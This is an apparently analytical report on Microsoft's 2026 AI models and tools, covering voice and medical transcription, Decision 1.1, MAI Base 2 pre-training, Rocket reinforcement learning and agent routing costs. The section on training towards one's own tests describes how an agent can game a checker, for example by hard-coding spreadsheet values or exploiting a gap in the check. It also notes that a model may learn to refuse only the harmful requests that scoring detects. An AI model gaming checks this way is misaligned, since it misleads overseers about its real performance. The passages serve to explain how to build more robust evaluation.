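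The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gives the transcription price as 54 cents per hour of audio until the end of the year. The cheaper of Microsoft's two new synthetic voices, MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, costs $15 per million characters. In a ten-minute call where the assistant speaks for half the time, transcription would cost 9 cents and the voice about 7 cents, plus the cost of the text model.

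One advantage of a chain is that every stage leaves a written record. If a customer complains of a slow answer about a bill, a developer can see whether speech recognition, the model, the billing system or the synthetic voice caused the delay, as Microsoft (2026) explains in its account of voice agents in Foundry. The developer can also replace one model without changing the others. But a transcript loses most of what a voice conveys besides words, so a text model can't tell from the word "fine" alone whether the caller is satisfied or about to hang up.

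MAI Realtime 1 replaces the chain with one model that takes in speech and produces speech. It is also "full duplex", meaning it listens while it talks. If a caller breaks in with "no, the other account", the model can change what it is saying without waiting for its turn.

Selected partners were testing the model for Microsoft by August. 钟 (2026) reported in *微软测试首款自研全双工AI语音模型MAI Realtime*, citing the site TestingCatalog, that the test version handled 16 languages, including Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, and could switch between them mid-conversation. By comparison, Microsoft's transcription model handles 60. The test version had two voices, Victoria and Grant, and could not sing or make sound effects. A panel showed developers the delay, the processing steps and the model's thinking during the conversation, so developers can inspect at least part of how a single speech model works.

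Microsoft doesn't seem to have published a price for MAI Realtime 1, or figures for its delay, its handling of interruptions or its success at tasks. A useful test would measure how long callers wait for a reply, how quickly the model stops when they interrupt, and whether it keeps talking, as it should, when they only murmur "mm-hm".

Figures exist for a similarly named model, Microsoft Realtime Flash 1, a low-cost speech-to-speech model for customer service and appointment booking that is now in preview on Foundry. Microsoft lists it separately from MAI Realtime 1 and has not explained how the two are related, so its results can't replace the missing figures for MAI Realtime 1. They do indicate what Microsoft can achieve in live speech.

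Microsoft tested Realtime Flash 1 on τ³-Voice, a benchmark of customer-service calls. It averaged 70.9, 7.2 points more than the 63.7 for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.1. Its leads in the three types of call average only 4.7 points if each type counts equally, so the types must have different weights. Microsoft's figures almost exactly fit weights based on the number of tasks of each type in τ²-bench, an earlier version of the benchmark with 278 tasks.

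| Type of call | Tasks in τ²-bench | Realtime Flash 1's lead, in points | The same lead, in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 114 | +16.6 | +19 |
| Retail | 114 | +3.5 | +4 |
| Airline | 50 | −6.0 | −3 |
| All | 278 | +7.2 | +20 |

If this reconstruction is right, nearly the whole lead comes from telecom calls. The sampling error of the telecom difference is about 6 points, so that lead is probably real. The differences in retail and airline calls are small enough to be chance. An airline therefore has little reason to reject the model over three tasks or to choose it for its 7.2-point average lead.

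The choice of rival also favours Microsoft, because OpenAI had made a newer voice model, GPT-Live-1, available to developers on 10 September. Like MAI Realtime 1, it listens and speaks at the same time, and it can pass harder work to other models and tools, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. Microsoft added GPT-Live-1 to Foundry in the same announcement that reported the test against GPT-realtime-2.1.

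Realtime Flash 1 led GPT-realtime-2.1-Mini, OpenAI's smaller model, by 39.2 points, a gap too large to be due to chance. The Mini is also the closer competitor because Microsoft sells its model on low cost, so this result is more relevant than the headline result to a company choosing between cheap voice models.

### Dragon Copilot Transcribe

Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for doctors and nurses, drafts notes from what is said in a consultation. Dragon Copilot Transcribe first turns the speech into text, and any mistake it makes can pass into the notes. *Microsoft tests Dragon Copilot nursing AI beyond med-surg units* (Bruce, 2026) reported that the company was testing the nursing version outside general medical and surgical wards and adding a mode in which nurses practise on simulated patients.

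The model behind it may be MAI-Transcribe-2, which Microsoft released for general use in September, according to DoNews' *微软发布自研医疗语音模型MAI-Transcribe-2* (2026). If so, Microsoft's news at Ignite was that it had moved its medical product to its own model. DoNews also reports that the model now transcribes all the product's consultations, about 10 million a month, and that about a third of American doctors use it. DoNews labels the article as machine-written, so these figures need confirmation from Microsoft.

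The usual measure of a transcription model is its word error rate. A tester compares the transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the model replaced, left out or added:

word error rate = (replaced + omitted + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a doctor says, "Take fifteen milligrams of prednisolone every morning with your breakfast." If the model leaves out "of" and "your", it has made two errors in ten words, a rate of 20%, but the meaning is intact. If its only mistake is writing "fifty" for "fifteen", the rate is 10%, but the patient's record now shows more than three times the intended dose.

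DoNews gives the model's word error rate as 5.2%. Microsoft had reported the same figure in September as an average on FLEURS, according to Wallstreetcn. FLEURS tests transcription across many languages, using recordings of people reading sentences aloud. Speech in a medical consultation is different because people mumble, talk over each other and use the names of drugs.

Artificial Analysis measured a much lower rate, 2.0%, the second best in its ranking. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 hits near-top accuracy at $1.67 per 1,000 minutes* (2026) quotes that result. The two rates don't conflict, since they come from different recordings, and an average over dozens of languages will include some that the model handles poorly. But Artificial Analysis doesn't appear to have used medical recordings either. For the streaming version of the model, half the test audio comes from AA-AgentTalk,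 and a quarter each from VoxPopuli (speeches from the European Parliament) and Earnings22 (companies' calls with investors).

The model is fast and cheap enough for medical transcription. It works about 411 times faster than real time, so it can transcribe a 15-minute consultation in a little over two seconds. This would cost 2.5 cents at the public price. Transcribing 10 million such consultations would cost about $250,000 a month, which is very little for a service that a third of a country's doctors use. A hospital could afford to pay much more for a model that made fewer dangerous mistakes.

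A hospital can't tell from an average error rate how many dangerous mistakes to expect, because the rate counts every word equally. Common words like "the" and "you" make up much of any conversation, and models rarely get them wrong in a way that matters. Drug names are rare in ordinary speech, so a general model has had fewer chances to learn them. Some also sound alike, such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine that doctors prescribe for itching and anxiety. A model could confuse the two every time and its overall error rate would hardly change.

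Doctors are supposed to check the notes, which catches some errors, such as garbled words. But they may miss a wrong dose that is still plausible, especially at the end of a long day. At 10 million consultations a month, one uncorrected mistake in every 10,000 consultations would affect 1,000 patients a month. DoNews reports that the model marks the time of each word, which could help if Dragon Copilot lets a doctor click on a dose and hear the original recording.

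Microsoft has since released a better general model, *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026), published on 3 December. It supports 65 languages and costs 10 cents per hour of audio, practically the same as MAI-Transcribe-2. Developers can give it up to 10,000 "bias keywords", words likely to occur in the audio. A hospital could list every drug it prescribes, which should make the model less likely to confuse a drug name with an ordinary word. This may do little to distinguish two drugs that are both on the list, and it can't help with "fifteen" and "fifty". A strong bias could also lead the model to write a listed drug when the speaker said something else.

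The most useful figure would be the share of drug names and doses the model gets right in real consultations, with results for different accents and noisy rooms, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have published one.

### Decision 1.1

A developer gives Decision 1.1 a situation, a question and a fixed set of possible answers, and the model scores the answers. Microsoft (2026) gives the example of a customer who writes, "I was charged twice for my subscription." The model decides whether the message should go to billing, technical support or account management, and another model or a person then writes the reply.

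A chat model can do the same job, but it writes free text, so it may add a long explanation or name a department that doesn't exist. Decision 1.1 can only choose from the list, but this also means it can't indicate that the list is wrong, so it's wise to include "none of these" among the options.

According to Nopanen (2026), in *Microsoft-Decision-1 available in Microsoft Foundry*, the first version, Decision-1, could answer three kinds of question: yes or no, which one, and how much. Nopanen compared using a large general model for such questions to "hiring a novelist to sort your mail". Agents face them constantly, for instance when checking whether the next step is safe to run or whether the documents cited in an answer support it.

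Version 1.1 is more than twice as fast and accepts images as well as text, so it can route a complaint from a screenshot. Microsoft built it on the 26B A4 version of Google's Gemma 4, which has about 26 billion parameters and uses about 4 billion of them for each token. Microsoft added its own software for running the model and trained it further in decision-making, but has said little about the data used in that training.

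Microsoft tested the model on 102 benchmarks with more than 385,000 questions that it had kept out of the training data. The model averaged 78.8% accuracy and led in seven of nine categories of ability. With so many questions, chance has almost no effect on the average. But it is hard to tell what the average means for a particular company, because it mixes many kinds of questions, and 78.8% would be poor on easy yes-or-no questions and excellent on hard ones with 20 options. A company can learn more by testing the model on a few hundred of its own past decisions.

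Roughly one wrong answer in five would be too many for most automatic systems, so the confidence scores matter. Microsoft says it has improved their calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer a 90% confidence score, the answer is right about 90% of the time, so a company can use the scores to decide which answers a person should check. Suppose sending a request to the wrong department costs $5 and having a person check it costs 50 cents. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10%, so the software should act alone only when the score is at least 90%. If a mistake would cost $500, the threshold rises to 99.9%, and few models are calibrated well enough to trust at that level.

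Microsoft also offers the model as a judge in Foundry's evaluation tools, where it scores other models' outputs. A consistent bias would do more harm here than occasional random errors, because a developer might adjust a whole product to fit that bias.

Decision 1.1 is generally available on Foundry, OpenRouter and Vercel. On Foundry it costs between 4.2 and 5 cents per million input tokens, depending on where the data is processed, and Microsoft doesn't charge for output. A million decisions with 500 input tokens each would cost $21 at the lowest rate.

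*MS, 디시전 1.1 공개* (남, 2026) reports the headline claim that Decision 1.1 is ten times faster than existing language models at a two-hundredth of the cost. The cost figure is plausible if the comparison is with a large model that reasons before it answers. GPT-6.1 Sol would cost 200 times as much if it wrote about 320 tokens for each of those 500-token decisions. But few companies would pay for that much reasoning to sort their messages. GPT-6 Luna, answering in 20 tokens, would cost about $60 for the same million decisions, only three times as much as Decision 1.1. For a company already using a small model, the speed and the confidence scores are better reasons to switch than the price.

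## How the models are trained: MAI Base 2, Rocket and tuning inside products

Decision 1.1 began as a Google model, but Microsoft also trains large models from scratch, in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens, and in doing so learns language, facts and code. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Much of post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the kinds of attempts that score well more likely. Microsoft then trains some models further for a particular product, such as Excel.

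### MAI Base 2

Microsoft AI (2026) announced its newest base model, MAI Base 2, on 15 October. It is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, which some reports round to three trillion. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, Microsoft trained the model in August and September and used part of its efficiency gains to make it larger instead of reducing the cost of the run. MAI-Thinking-1 is built on the previous base model, MAI Base 1.

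| | MAI Base 1 | MAI Base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 35 billion | 80 billion |
| Pre-training tokens | 30 trillion | About 50 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 processors | 8,192 | 16,000 |
| Compute, in operations (estimate) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

In a mixture of experts, a small router decides which experts process each token. MAI Base 1 has 512 experts and uses eight at a time. Adding experts lets a model store more knowledge with little extra computation per token. But the experts run on different processors, and processors whose experts receive fewer tokens finish early and wait for the rest.

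Microsoft reduced this waste by managing memory better and spreading the work more evenly. Le Monde Informatique reports that the expert layers now use 35% of the processors' capacity, up from 24%, so the same calculation takes about two thirds as long as before. The saving made it practical to use experts in every layer of the model.

Microsoft also changed the optimizer, the procedure that sets how far to adjust each parameter after a batch of text. The usual optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately. Microsoft adopted Muon, which adjusts a whole grid of parameters at once and keeps a few strong patterns from dominating the adjustment. Models trained with Muon often learn more from the same amount of text. But each grid may be spread over many processors, which then have to exchange more data, so Microsoft had to adapt Muon to limit this traffic.

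About 18% of the training tokens, or some 9 trillion, relate to images. The other 41 trillion or so are more than were used to pre-train MAI Base 1. Learning from images should help a model read charts, scanned forms and screenshots, which are common in office work. It could also let a coding agent look at the web page it has just built.

Outsiders know less about where the text came from. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report, states that Microsoft excluded AI-written text from MAI Base 1's pre-training. But Microsoft has not disclosed the full set of datasets and data providers, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, a news analysis from DeepLearning.AI. A bank that cares about Suleyman's promise of clean, commercially licensed data therefore has to take his word or ask for guarantees in its contract.

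### Estimating the compute

A common rule gives the approximate number of calculations in a training run:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. With 80 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens, MAI Base 2 took about 6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²⁵, operations. This estimate is probably a little low because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another.

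The length of the run is roughly consistent with the efficiency of Microsoft's earlier training. If 16,000 processors performed 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 38 days, each averaged about 460 trillion operations a second. A GB200 processor can do roughly 2,500 trillion at 16-bit precision, so the run used about 18% of the processors' theoretical capacity. The Chinese reading notes *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读* report that Microsoft raised this figure from 18% to 22% while developing MAI Base 1.

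The new run used nearly four times as much compute as pre-training MAI Base 1. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties to test it and report serious incidents. By this estimate, MAI Base 2 is well above that threshold, while MAI Base 1 was below it.

The final run was affordable for a company of Microsoft's size. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a start-up that develops coding models, puts the cost of a run of about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations on the same type of processor at about $4 million. At that rate, MAI Base 2 would have cost about $60 million, excluding earlier experiments, staff, data and all later training.

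### Matching DeepSeek with a twelfth of the compute

Microsoft claims that MAI Base 2 can match DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, an open-weight base model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with as little as a twelfth of the compute. According to Le Monde Informatique, the reduction ranged from 4.2-fold to 12.3-fold, depending on the evaluation.

Microsoft is claiming that its method would have reached DeepSeek's level with a much smaller training run, not that it used less compute than DeepSeek. Magic estimates that it matched the DeepSeek model with a fiftieth of the compute, about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. This implies that DeepSeek used about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the estimate for MAI Base 2. Microsoft ran its method for far longer than it says matching DeepSeek would have required, and reports that the finished model beats every open-weight base model it tested, including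 models from Kimi, Qwen and MiMo.

Magic's figure of one-fiftieth of the compute is a larger saving than Microsoft's one-twelfth, so savings of this size are not unheard of. But Magic's results show how much such a figure depends on the test and the model used for comparison. Magic measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen in training, then calculated how much less compute its own method would need to do equally well.

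| Text to predict | Saving against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Against Kimi K2 | Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48-fold | 31-fold | 47-fold |
| Recent research papers | 45-fold | 41-fold | 35-fold |
| Worked solutions to maths problems | 127-fold | 58-fold | 15-fold |

On the maths problems, Magic could have advertised a 127-fold or 15-fold saving, depending on the rival it chose. DeepSeek's model gives the highest figure in every row, so comparing with it may make Microsoft look better too, although the two companies used different tests.

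Small measurement errors also have large effects. When Magic increased its compute tenfold, its score for predicting private code improved by only about 4%. At that rate, a fault that made a rival's score 1% worse would increase the apparent saving in compute by about three quarters. Magic found faults in some of the software it used to run the open models, and asked another company to check its results for such faults. It also used different software to prepare its test documents than it used for its training data, because a model can learn the quirks of its developer's text extraction and then seem to predict better than it does. Microsoft's comparison would need similar precautions to be convincing.

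A test that Microsoft didn't design offers some support. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that MAI Base 2 had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on an evaluation set from OpenAI. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. OpenAI's models scored about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest ones. Suleyman said that Microsoft's model was roughly comparable to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

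If these figures are natural logarithms per token, MAI Base 2 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 44%, compared with 40% for GPT-4. Per-token comparisons between companies require care, because shorter tokens are easier to predict and some models split text into shorter tokens than others. Magic avoids the problem by measuring errors per byte of text.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure for a different purpose: he wanted leading developers to report it and agree on limits they wouldn't cross until safety monitoring had caught up. Microsoft was the first to report a score, which is much easier than accepting a limit. Perplexity is attractive for this use because developers can measure it before post-training, but two models with the same score may differ greatly in ability afterwards.

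### Learning from attempts

Microsoft is using Rocket, its software for reinforcement learning, to turn MAI Base 2 into a reasoning model. Microsoft AI announced Rocket on X, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* reported on 24 November.

Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 with a modified form of group relative policy optimization, a common method, and Rocket's method is probably similar. The model attempts the same task several times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training compares each score with the group's average. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and two of eight attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt is 0.75 above average and each failed one is 0.25 below. The training makes the tokens in the two successful attempts more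 likely and those in the other six a little less likely. Then the updated model tries new tasks.

If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The developer therefore has to keep finding harder tasks as the model improves, ones it can solve some of the time.

Progress also slows down. Microsoft's technical report describes the gains from its method as log-linear, meaning that each equal step in performance requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. If ten times as much training adds five points to a score, the next five points take ten times as much again. A developer that wants to keep improving a model therefore needs runs that last for weeks or months. According to Times of Oman's *Microsoft steps up efforts to build advanced AI models* (2026), Microsoft designed Rocket for runs of this length on thousands of processors.

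Most of the processors generate attempts, because a model has to write each attempt one token at a time, while training can process the finished text all at once. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job for MAI-Thinking-1, 4,096 processors generated attempts and 768 used them to train the model, according to *MAI-1*.

### Why long runs go wrong

The two groups of processors run different software, one designed for writing quickly and the other for calculating adjustments. Even with identical parameters, they round numbers differently and so calculate slightly different probabilities for each token. Training uses these probabilities to calculate how far to adjust the model. If one system overstated every token's probability by 0.1%, its probability for a whole 1,000-token attempt would be 2.7 times the correct value. Real errors partly cancel out, and developers can limit their effect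 by treating tokens separately. But over thousands of updates, a small consistent error can skew the adjustments enough to make the model's answers worse.

A mixture of experts is especially prone to this problem because a tiny rounding difference can make the router pick a different expert, so that the two systems are in effect running different models. Microsoft says it improved the numerical consistency between the two systems, but the news reports don't explain how. Microsoft could have made both systems calculate in the same way, which may slow down text generation, or recorded which experts each token used and reused that record in training.

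Generating attempts takes most of the processors, so moving that work to Microsoft's own chip, the more power-efficient Maia 200, could save a lot of electricity. But different chips round numbers differently, so generating attempts on Maia and training the model on Nvidia's processors might widen the mismatch that Rocket is meant to reduce.

Slow attempts can also leave processors idle. If most of 1,000 attempts at coding tasks finish in five minutes but a few take an hour because the agent keeps running slow tests, waiting for all of them leaves most of the processors unused for 55 minutes. Training can start with the finished attempts instead, but the slow ones will then come from an older version of the model, which makes them less reliable for training the new one. Dropping the slow attempts teaches the model to avoid long tasks.

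Even if each processor failed only once in five years, a group of 4,864 would have a failure about every nine hours. Stopping everything each time would be expensive, particularly when agents are halfway through long tasks. Microsoft had already worked on this problem for pre-training. It kept the MAI Base 1 run productive about 90% of the time by saving copies of the model in the background while training continued. It still lost 51 hours, including 18 to slow processors and 6.5 to repeating work after failures. Microsoft says Rocket lets it recover from hardware failures and add or remove processors without restarting the run.

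Other developers have solved similar problems. On 4 December MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) described the system that the Chinese company used to train its three-trillion-parameter M4 model on 10,000 processors. A company that wants to train models of this size needs a system like Rocket, but Microsoft has not shown that Rocket gives it an advantage over its rivals.

### Passing Claude Opus 4.8

As evidence that Rocket works, Microsoft said its model had recently passed Claude Opus 4.8 on an aggregate reasoning benchmark and should pass GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks. Times of Oman reports that the aggregate combines several public and private evaluations, but doesn't name them or give their weights or the models' scores.

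One advantage of private evaluations is that a model can't have seen the answers on the web. But nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether these evaluations resemble the tasks the model practised on. An average can also hide a serious weakness, as it did with MAI Code 2's results on SWE-Atlas. And because a developer may test a model hundreds of times during training, the first score that beats a rival's is likely to be a lucky one. Repeated tests of a finished version would be better evidence.

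The claim is still some evidence that Rocket's training is stable and progressing. An unstable run would not keep improving on a broad set of tests, and Microsoft would have little reason to predict publicly that its model would pass GPT-5.6 Sol if progress had stalled. How the model compares with its rivals will be much clearer once customers can use it.

### Hill-climbing inside products

In mathematics, hill-climbing means searching for a good solution by making a small change, keeping it if the score goes up, and repeating. Microsoft AI uses the term for its whole approach to building models. In its technical report, it argues that progress depends less on any single model than on a "hill-climbing machine" that can keep improving them. Inside a product, the aim is to improve a model at one kind of work.

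In July 2026 Microsoft said it had taken a checkpoint of a coding model (a saved copy of its parameters) and trained it further for Excel. Programming is good preparation for spreadsheet work because a formula is a small program, and a coding agent has already learned to test and correct its work. A program can also check much of the result, which makes it easy to score thousands of attempts.

Microsoft later made MAI Work Flash from MAI Code 2 Flash in the same way. The first security model also began as a coding model. Microsoft seems to treat its small coding models as a general starting point for agents. One expensive training run can then serve several products, each needing only a shorter run of its own. But a model can lose old skills as it learns new ones, so a version for Excel may be worse at programming than the original.

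Customers can do something similar through a service called Frontier Tuning. Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine*, the launch post from June, compares the practice environments to private training gyms where a model learns from a company's own workflows. In Microsoft's (2026) account for developers, an agent works in an isolated environment, the software records everything it does, and the result is scored against a rubric, or list of marking criteria. The customer then uses the scores to improve the agent and keeps the best version.

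The improvement can take two forms. The first revises the agent's instructions and its written descriptions of how to do particular jobs, without changing the model. This takes few resources and is easy to undo. The second trains the model further, changing its parameters, which can teach it things that are hard to put into words.

Microsoft tells customers that they can swap the model and keep what the agent has learned. That is true of instructions, though they may need some rewriting for a new model. It is only partly true of further training, because a customer cannot copy the adjusted parameters from MAI Code 2 Flash into an OpenAI model. The customer would keep its records and marking criteria but have to pay for the training again. So a customer that relies heavily on further training becomes more dependent on Microsoft's models.

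### Training towards one's own tests

Hill-climbing improves whatever the developer measures. Suppose an Excel agent has to add a column of monthly growth rates, and a checking program compares the cell values with the correct numbers. The agent could calculate the rates and type them in as fixed numbers. It would get full marks, but the column would be wrong as soon as someone corrected a sales figure. The agent will learn this shortcut through reinforcement learning if it is easier than writing formulas. A better checker would change a few sales figures and test whether the growth rates change too.

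*ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) presents a Microsoft system that scores agents by the final state of the software they worked on. This is harder to fool than a check of what the agent says. For example, an agent that claims to have issued a refund gets no credit unless the refund is in the records. Microsoft uses the same kind of check to catch an agent's failures and to reward it in training. Using one check for both saves work, but if the check has a gap, training teaches the agent to exploit it and the test doesn't detect the problem.

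Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it, by using it to choose between models. If a team trains 20 equally good versions of a model and tests them on a benchmark the size of DeepSWE, the sampling error for each score is about four points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will look about seven or eight points better than it is. The effect would be smaller in practice because the versions would all attempt the same tasks, but it could still be as large as MAI Code 2's lead over Opus 5.5 on that benchmark.

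There is no direct evidence that this happened with the Ignite models, but one result from June fits the pattern. MAI-Code-1-Flash came within two points of the much larger MAI-Thinking-1 on SWE-Bench Pro. That could mean Microsoft trained it narrowly for that kind of task, but it could equally mean that a specialist model doesn't need to be large.

Microsoft has some protection against the problem. It evaluated MAI Base 2 on test sets kept out of the training data, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes people's preferences as a direct check on whether better benchmark scores lead to a better experience. Magic goes further by writing new tests for narrow subjects and using them only once per generation of models. A company tuning its own agent could do the same on a small scale by setting aside a few hundred recent jobs and looking at the results only when it is about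 to make a decision.

The same problem applies to safety, because Microsoft rewards safe behaviour in the same loop. A model might learn to refuse only the kinds of harmful request that the scoring system recognises. Testers who did not help design the rewards are more likely to find the kinds it still helps with.

### Which base model is behind which product

Microsoft doesn't seem to have confirmed that the seven models released at Ignite come from MAI Base 2, which it had announced a month earlier.

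| Ignite model | What it was built on |
|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | Undisclosed |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Undisclosed |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Undisclosed, though the first security model came from MAI-Code-1-Flash |
| MAI Image 2.7 | Undisclosed |
| MAI Realtime 1 | Undisclosed |
| Dragon Copilot Transcribe | Possibly MAI-Transcribe-2, whose own base is undisclosed |
| Decision 1.1 | Google's Gemma 4 |

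Of the seven models, MAI Code 2 is the most likely to have been built on MAI Base 2. Pre-training ended in September, which left around two months for post-training. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, listed MAI Base 2, Rocket and the seven new models as three separate advances, and Microsoft was still training MAI Base 2 with Rocket a week after the launch. MAI Code 2 could have come from an early stage of that work, from MAI Base 1 or from a base model that Microsoft hasn't announced.

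The Flash models probably have smaller bases of their own. Further training normally doesn't change the number of parameters, and MAI-Code-1-Flash, with 137 billion, is far too small to be a retrained MAI Base 1. MAI Cyber 2 Flash and MAI Code 2 Flash may share a base, since their reported prices for fresh input and output are the same. This is weak evidence, though, because GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 also cost the same.

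If MAI Code 2 doesn't come from MAI Base 2, the pre-training results (the saving over DeepSeek and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol's base model) aren't evidence of how well it writes code.

### What "zero distillation" covers

In June Microsoft said it had trained its models with "zero distillation". In November it made the narrower claim that it was training MAI Base 2 without distillation from third-party models. The narrower claim is more accurate, because Microsoft used distillation from its own models to make MAI-Thinking-1. According to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, the company trained copies of its base model into specialists and then trained a single student model on their outputs.

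Bouchard, a co-founder of the training company Towards AI, makes the same distinction and points out that finding and checking human work is slow and expensive. Combining specialists is a sensible exception, because it lets separate teams improve a model's mathematics and programming at the same time without relying on another company.

Microsoft also has a technical argument for the policy. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a commentary on its data choices, summarises the argument this way: a model should learn its abilities rather than inherit them, because imitated abilities are less robust and harder to steer during long reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since a student model may copy the form of its teacher's reasoning without learning to recover from mistakes. Testing it would require applying the same reinforcement learning to two models of the same size, only one of which had been distilled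 at the start. The distilled model would begin with a higher score, but if Microsoft is right, the other would eventually overtake it.

No developer that trains on the public web can completely exclude the output of other companies' models. The web now contains a lot of text and code written by chatbots, often unlabeled, and filters miss some of it. Microsoft's claim is best understood to mean that it didn't deliberately use a rival's model to train its own.

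Decision 1.1 goes against the spirit of the policy because it starts from a model made entirely by Google. Google trained Gemma 3, the generation before Gemma 4, by distillation from a larger model, so Decision 1.1 may well have inherited abilities in the way Microsoft avoids elsewhere. Microsoft doesn't sell Decision 1.1 under the MAI name, so it doesn't contradict the company's claim about MAI models, but customers who want to know where a model's abilities come from would need to ask about each model separately.

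Tuning inside products could further weaken the claim that MAI models are free of distillation from rivals. Microsoft describes the record of an agent's completed work as a customer's most valuable training data, and many companies' agents currently run on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. If a company trains an MAI model on jobs that Anthropic's Claude completed successfully, the MAI model learns from Claude's outputs. The version that the company uses every day would then be partly distilled from a rival's model, even though the base model would not be.

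## Running agents: model routing, sandboxes, central governance and rules of conduct

A company that tunes agents for its own work may soon have hundreds of them, running on models from several developers. It has to decide which model does which job, what each agent can access and how much each agent may spend. Microsoft announced tools for all of this at Ignite. Smith interpreted these tools and MAI Code 2 as a shift towards managing AI coding as company infrastructure, like servers.

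Most of the tools are still in preview, so customers can try them but the features may change. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) lists the status of most of the Foundry tools. Microsoft (2026) does the same for Agent 365, its service for overseeing agents, which launched in May.

| Tool | Part of | Purpose | Status at Ignite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model router Auto | Foundry | Choosing a model for each request | Preview |
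| Microsoft Copilot harness | Foundry | Running agents in a sandbox that Microsoft manages | Public preview |
| Egress controls for hosted agents | Foundry | Limiting where agents can send data | Generally available |
| Fleet, Operations and cost controls | Foundry | Supervising agents and their spending | Public preview |
| Guardrails with custom rules | Foundry | Applying a company's own limits | Private preview |
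| Identities for agents on other companies' platforms | Agent 365 | Telling agents apart and controlling their access | Preview, with the rollout ending in December |
| Dynamic agent risk | Agent 365 | A continuously updated view of agents' risks | Preview |
| Business Analytics | Agent 365 | Comparing AI spending with its results | Early-access preview |

### Choosing a model for each request

A router is software that chooses which model handles a request. It can base this choice on signals such as the type of task, the request's length, the number of files involved and how well each model has done on similar jobs. The Foundry router that Microsoft offered in 2025 was a trained language model that weighed each prompt's apparent difficulty against the models' prices. Customers could set it to favour quality or cost. The new Auto version may use other signals. In his Ignite keynote, Nadella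 described the general aim as matching intelligence to the task at the best price, according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella unveils new models for coding, cybersecurity* (2026).

Even a crude routing signal can save a lot of money. Suppose a company's work is split evenly among tasks like those in Microsoft's four coding benchmarks. It sends tasks like those in SWE-Atlas, where Claude Opus 5.5 was far ahead, to Opus 5.5 and the rest to MAI Code 2. The average pass rate would be 66.8%, slightly above the 65.3% for Opus 5.5 alone. If each model's average cost applied to every kind of task, the company would pay an average of $1.81 per task instead of $6.31.

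Decision 1.1 could do the sorting for about two thousandths of a cent per request, and the software could send any case with a low confidence score to the stronger model.

A company can also choose a cheaper model in advance for a whole type of work. Foundry's Agent Optimizer has a preview feature that looks for cheaper configurations of an agent that meet the customer's quality standard. The developer compares the candidate with the current version and decides whether to switch. Choosing in advance is less flexible than routing each request, but easier to test, because the same model does the same job every time.

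Microsoft has a conflict of interest because it owns the router and probably keeps more of the money when a request goes to an MAI model than when it goes to an Anthropic model. There is no evidence that the router favours MAI models. A customer could check by running a sample of its own jobs through the router and then through each model separately.

### Trying the cheap model first

A router can also give every task to the cheap model first, check the result and pass the failures to a stronger model. Microsoft's July security system divided its work in a similar way, with a small model handling most tasks and GPT-5.4 handling the hardest.

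With MAI Code 2 first and Opus 5.5 second, the average bill at the promotional price is:

$0.309 + 36.8% × $6.306 = $2.63

That is 42% of the $6.31 it costs to send everything to Opus 5.5. The calculation assumes that a free check catches every failure and never rejects good work. It also assumes that the tasks MAI Code 2 fails cost Opus 5.5 no more than its average task. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

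| Changed assumption | Average bill per task |
|---|---|
| None | $2.63 |
| The check misses a quarter of failures | $2.05 |
| The check rejects a tenth of the good results | $3.03 |
| Checking each first attempt costs $1.50, the average price of a Copilot code review | $4.13 |
| The leftover tasks cost Opus 5.5 twice its average | $4.95 |
| MAI Code 2 is at list price | $2.94 |

Routing still costs less than using Opus 5.5 alone in every case. It would stop saving money only if running the leftover tasks on Opus 5.5 cost about 2.6 times the model's average.

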